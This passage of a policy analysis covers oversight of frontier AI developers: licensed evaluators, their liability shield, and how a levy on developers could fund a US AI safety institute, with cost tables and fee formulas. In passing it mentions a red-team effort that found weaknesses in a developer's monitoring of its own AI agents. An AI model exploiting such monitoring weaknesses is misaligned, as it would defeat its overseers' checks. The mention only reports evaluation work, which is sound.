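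Slow or expensive IVOs do lose business to competitors, but strict ones can too, just as garages that failed cars lost customers. King would presumably point to the licence as the safeguard. Commerce must revoke the licence of an IVO whose approved models turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had ignored it. Reporting a fault is therefore an IVO's best protection. Developers also can't edit a bad report before officials see it, because the IVO must send it to both at the same time.

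These rules are better than anything in the White House accord. But the threat of losing a licence works only if somebody discovers that an approval was wrong, and a model with poor safeguards may cause no visible disaster for years. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Injured people could sue only for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of that. The protection helps small evaluators enter the market, since few could insure themselves against a catastrophe, but it removes one of an auditor's usual reasons to be careful.

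Under Gujarat's old system, pollution auditors also needed certificates and could lose them for a false report, but they still invented readings because almost nobody checked. So the most valuable clause in the bill may be the one that lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. It seems to let the Under Secretary use a different IVO from the one the developer hired, though it doesn't specify who would pay. Congress should make the developer pay and let officials choose the IVO. Otherwise, the office's lack of money will discourage it from ordering an extra assessment.

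Congress could have the Under Secretary assign each developer a licensed IVO for its regular assessments as well. The developer would still pay, so this would need hardly any public money. IVOs would no longer compete to please developers, but they could compete for assignments if officials judged the quality of their past reports. The change would matter little at first if Commerce had licensed only two or three IVOs, and some developers would object to giving a firm they didn't trust access to their most secret work. Developers could have the right to reject one assigned IVO for a stated conflict of interest, but not to keep rejecting IVOs until they got the one they wanted.

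## What a levy would cost each developer

A levy that raised $100 million a year, the minimum Sexton wants for CAISI, would cost a large AI developer about 0.1 percent of its revenue. But a levy might also have to pay for audits and accident investigations.

### Whether $100 million is enough

Most of the money would pay for staff. IFP, a think tank, estimated in May 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work the president's AI plan assigns it, or $26 million for a limited version. IFP assumed that each post costs about $350,000 a year, all in. It then added 10 percent for other overheads, and on top of that 10 percent for outside contracts and 8 percent for computing. On those assumptions, $84 million would pay for about 185 posts.

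The table gives a similar estimate that includes audits and investigations. It assumes fewer staff than IFP does, because private auditors would do some of the work. Everything in the middle column is an assumption, although published costs support some of the prices.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 150 posts at $350,000 | $52.5 million |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff costs | $5.3 million |
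| Outside contracts and grants | 10% of staff costs and overheads | $5.8 million |
| Computing for standard tests | 20 models, 5,000 runs each at $10 | $1 million |
| Computing for very long tests | 20 models, 250 runs each at $1,200 | $6 million |
| Computing for accident investigations | 4 investigations at $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| Audits | 5 developers at $3 million | $15 million |
| Total | | About $87 million |

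On these assumptions, $100 million would leave about $13 million a year to build up a reserve.

A run is one attempt by an AI model at one task. The $10 price comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which let models use up to 50 million tokens per run on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that these runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Simpler tests cost less. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each.

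Long tests could cost far more. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a task that takes a person an hour takes a model millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. If AISI's most expensive run used all its 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200. Testers can't skip the long runs, because models solved about 8 percent of AISI's hacking tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. If each long run took four billion tokens, the long runs would cost $24 million and the total would be about $105 million.

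IFP seems optimistic in expecting that tests, once built, can run for many years without major updates, freeing engineers for other work. Models used to solve almost none of a set of hard hacking tasks from the security company Irregular, and they now solve about 60 percent. Once models pass nearly every task, testers need a harder set.

The cost of audits is the least certain item. Three million dollars would pay for eight or nine people to audit one developer all year. A narrow check costs much less. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. That work would cost about $20,000 in staff time at IFP's rate. The fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would have collected far more, $10 million to $50 million from each top company, which is roughly what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. At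 $10 million per developer, five audits would raise the total to about $122 million. Anthropic's plans with Accenture imply about $200 million a year for one developer.

$100 million looks like enough for a public institute and modest audits, but not for a deep audit of every large developer. If developers paid for their regular audits separately, as the FRONTIER Act would require, the levy would have to cover about $72 million.

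Other estimates vary widely. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger version of CAISI that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Setting it up, with its own high-security computing, would cost another $155 million to $275 million. That could use up nearly three years of the levy, so Congress would do better to pay for it once out of taxes. Britain's AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources. If the United States needed 300 staff, within the range Stein and colleagues suggest, salaries and related costs alone would come to $105 million.

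Developers' cooperation affects the cost too. METR uses free tokens from developers, and a law requiring free access for testers would eliminate most of the computing costs in the table. If developers withhold access, a bigger budget only partly makes up for it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each one's access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. But detecting that a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another required access to the model's inner layers.

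### Dividing the bill among five firms

Suppose five firms with yearly revenues of $0.6 billion, $2 billion, $10 billion, $30 billion and $60 billion have to pay the $100 million. The largest two are about the size of OpenAI and Anthropic, or somewhat smaller.

The simplest method is an equal split of $20 million each. This would take 3.3 percent of the smallest firm's revenue and 0.03 percent of the largest firm's. A fairer method charges each firm in proportion to its revenue above a threshold:

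*charge = T × (R − E) / S*

Here *T* is the total to raise, *R* is the firm's revenue, *E* is the threshold and *S* is the sum of each firm's revenue above the threshold. A firm with revenue below *E* pays nothing. With a threshold of $500 million, the five firms' revenues exceed it by $0.1 billion, $1.5 billion, $9.5 billion, $29.5 billion and $59.5 billion, so *S* is $100.1 billion and the rate is about 0.1 percent.

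| Firm's revenue | Equal split | Share of revenue | Charge above the threshold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion | $20 million | 3.3% | $0.1 million | 0.02% |
| $2 billion | $20 million | 1.0% | $1.5 million | 0.07% |
| $10 billion | $20 million | 0.2% | $9.5 million | 0.09% |
| $30 billion | $20 million | 0.07% | $29.5 million | 0.10% |
| $60 billion | $20 million | 0.03% | $59.4 million | 0.10% |

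Charging only for revenue above the $500 million threshold avoids a sudden bill for a growing firm. If a sixth firm's revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million, it would owe about $1,000 under this formula. It would owe nearly half a million dollars if the levy applied to all its revenue once it passed the threshold, and $16.7 million under an equal split.

The exemption is worth about $500,000 to every firm above the threshold, so a developer could save money by splitting into several companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives, prevents this for its own thresholds by counting a developer together with its affiliates. A levy should also count them together.

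Raising the threshold much higher, to $5 billion, would change the bills little. The two smallest firms, which together would have paid only $1.6 million under the lower threshold, would pay nothing. The others would owe $5.9 million, $29.4 million and $64.7 million. The $10 billion firm would pay less than before because half its revenue would now be exempt.

Developers could afford even a far larger levy. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on its institute to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget. Raising that much would take a rate of about 0.85 percent, and the largest firm would owe about $505 million. At the 0.1 percent rate, a developer that passed on the whole levy would add 10 cents to a $100 bill. Competition already moves prices by much more. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan,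 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### Choosing what to charge on

Revenue is only one possible fee base, and developers could avoid or dispute any of them.

| Fee base | Main error | How a developer could cut its bill |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | Includes advertising, shops and other businesses | Put its AI work in a separate company, if the law ignores affiliates |
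| AI revenue | Companies count sales through partners differently | Record AI income as search or advertising income |
| AI spending | The same computers train models and serve customers | Describe training costs as the cost of serving customers |
| Capital spending | Misses rented computers and includes warehouses | Rent computers instead of buying them |
| Training compute | Misses the computing a model uses while answering | Train a smaller model and let it compute for longer |
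| Number of models | Treats a minor model like a major one | Release fewer models, or call new ones updates |

Total revenue is easy to check but has little to do with AI at some companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. OpenAI's revenue is currently running at about $50 billion a year, so Alphabet would pay about seven times as much as OpenAI. Amazon, with $638 billion, would pay about 13 times as much as OpenAI, largely because of its retail sales.

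AI revenue is closer to the right quantity but harder to define. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that when a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's annualized revenue would be about $70 billion instead of $50 billion. If only these two companies paid the levy, and Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $17 billion a quarter, OpenAI would owe about $42 million by its own method and $51 million by Anthropic's. The law would have to set one method for all developers and decide who pays the levy on the cloud company's cut, so that the same revenue isn't charged twice.

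When revenue grows fast, it matters which year's revenue a levy is based on. Anthropic took in about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Its revenue for the first half of 2026, reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter. If revenue rose steadily in between, its 2025 total was $4 billion to $7 billion. A 2026 levy based on 2025 revenue would therefore have charged Anthropic as if it were at most about a tenth of its current size, and other developers would have made up the difference.

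Company forecasts would be an unreliable basis for the levy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. It would be better to use actual revenue from the latest four quarters and update the bills twice a year.

Profit would be a worse base than either kind of revenue. Anthropic would have owed nothing under a levy on profit for the first nine months of 2026. CNBC, quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), reported that the company had revenue of $33.24 billion in that period but a net loss of $104 billion, mostly because of accounting changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar items.

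A levy based on AI spending has the advantage of reaching start-ups that have no sales yet. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts. That definition works for a threshold, but if it were used to calculate the fee, a developer that spent more on security or safety tests would owe more. Excluding those costs would remove the penalty but give developers a reason to describe ordinary development as safety work.

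The 0.05 percent charge on capital spending that Koivula and Tlaie proposed could raise far more than they expected. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested a total of $740 billion in a year, the charge would raise $370 million, an average of more than $90 million per company. Koivula and Tlaie expected no company to pay more than about $50 million. They meant to count only capital spending on general-purpose AI, but somebody would have to separate that from spending on warehouses and ordinary data centres.

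The rate would have to fall to about 0.014 percent to raise only $100 million from these four companies. The charge would still miss most of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic spread that over ten years and all of it counted as its capital spending, a 0.05 percent charge would cost it about $45 million a year. Much of it may never count, because other companies will own the computers.

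A levy based on training compute would allow a different kind of substitution. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, estimates that a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using about 25 times as much computing when the model answers. A developer could therefore cut its levy by 90 percent without losing performance on some tasks, though its running costs would rise. This has limits, because models with more training still do better with the same amount of computing when answering, especially on long and difficult tasks. A large company is unlikely to weaken its best model to save a few million dollars, but it might well do so to stay below a threshold that also brought compulsory audits.

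With 20 models a year, a fee per model would be $5 million. The developer with $600 million in revenue would pay 0.8 percent of it for a single release, and the largest firm would pay less than 0.01 percent. The fee would be simple to apply if there were agreement on what counts as a model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and its companion Mythos 5.1 might count as one model or two, and a model used only inside a company might not count.

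It may be best to charge half of the levy in proportion to AI revenue and half in proportion to AI spending, because a developer would find it hard to hide both. A start-up with no sales that spent $10 billion on AI, out of $200 billion spent by all payers, would owe 5 percent of the $50 million spending half, or $2.5 million. An established developer with high sales and efficient research would still pay through the revenue half.

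### Which real developers would pay

Public figures show that the largest American developers would exceed either revenue threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic each bring in more than $5 billion every few months. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have total revenues in the hundreds of billions. They don't publish comparable figures for AI, but each would pass the $5 billion test if all its revenue counted. xAI would pass too, because the law would presumably count affiliates and its parent, SpaceX, has a large rocket and satellite business.

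The threshold of 10^26 operations is harder to check, because developers don't always publish how much computing they used. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other companies' models as well as training their own. Between five and eight American developers would probably pay the levy, and raising the revenue threshold from $500 million to $5 billion would exempt few of them, if any.

Some companies that matter for safety would pay nothing:

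- Research ventures without products. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 and had nothing to sell.
- Developers that need less computing. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. For DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024, that gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.
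- Foreign developers without offices or sales in the country.
- Companies that run open-weight models for customers but train none themselves.

AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. For most of 2025, open-weight models lagged by six to ten months. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems within about a year of the best, so both models would count as frontier AI on those tasks, however much computing power their developers used. A definition based on capability would bring them into the testing programme, but the US government would still struggle to collect money from their developers. It could charge American cloud companies based on the revenue they earn from running such models, but it couldn't charge people who download the models and run them on their own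 machines.

Thresholds can also apply to companies they weren't meant for. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model), so a bank that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model could arguably count as a frontier developer. Under a levy on total revenue, a bank with $50 billion in sales would then owe as much as OpenAI. The act's spending threshold avoids this, and a levy would need a similar condition.

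### If a large payer leaves

With so few payers, each firm's bill depends heavily on whether the others keep paying. If the largest of the five hypothetical firms went bankrupt or moved its AI business abroad, and the institute still needed $100 million, the other four would have to cover its share.

| Firm's revenue | Charge with five firms | Charge with four firms |
|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |
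| $2 billion | $1.5 million | $3.7 million |
| $10 billion | $9.5 million | $23.4 million |
| $30 billion | $29.5 million | $72.7 million |
| $60 billion | $59.4 million | – |

Every remaining bill would be about two and a half times as large. The rate would still be about 0.25 percent of revenue above the threshold, which the firms could afford, but they would have good reason to complain about a sudden increase they did nothing to cause. The institute's costs would hardly fall, because most of the staff work on methods that serve every developer. In the cost estimate, losing one developer saves only $3 million on audits and a little computing.

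If the law fixed the rate instead of the total, the four firms' bills would stay the same and the institute would lose $59.4 million. A reserve of 14 weeks' costs, the most the FDA may keep, would be about $27 million, less than half of the first year's loss.

Capping any one firm's share would make the institute less dependent on the largest developer, but medium-sized ones would pay more. With a cap of 40 percent, the two largest firms would each pay $40 million, and the $10 billion firm's bill would rise from $9.5 million to $17.1 million. Having taxpayers supply part of the budget would be fairer. If they paid half and the largest firm left, the $30 billion firm's bill would rise from about $15 million to $36 million, instead of from $29.5 million to $72.7 million.

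A law could also discourage developers from moving abroad by charging the levy on sales to American customers, wherever the company has its headquarters. A developer could then escape the levy only by giving up the American market, which would make little sense to save 0.1 percent of revenue.
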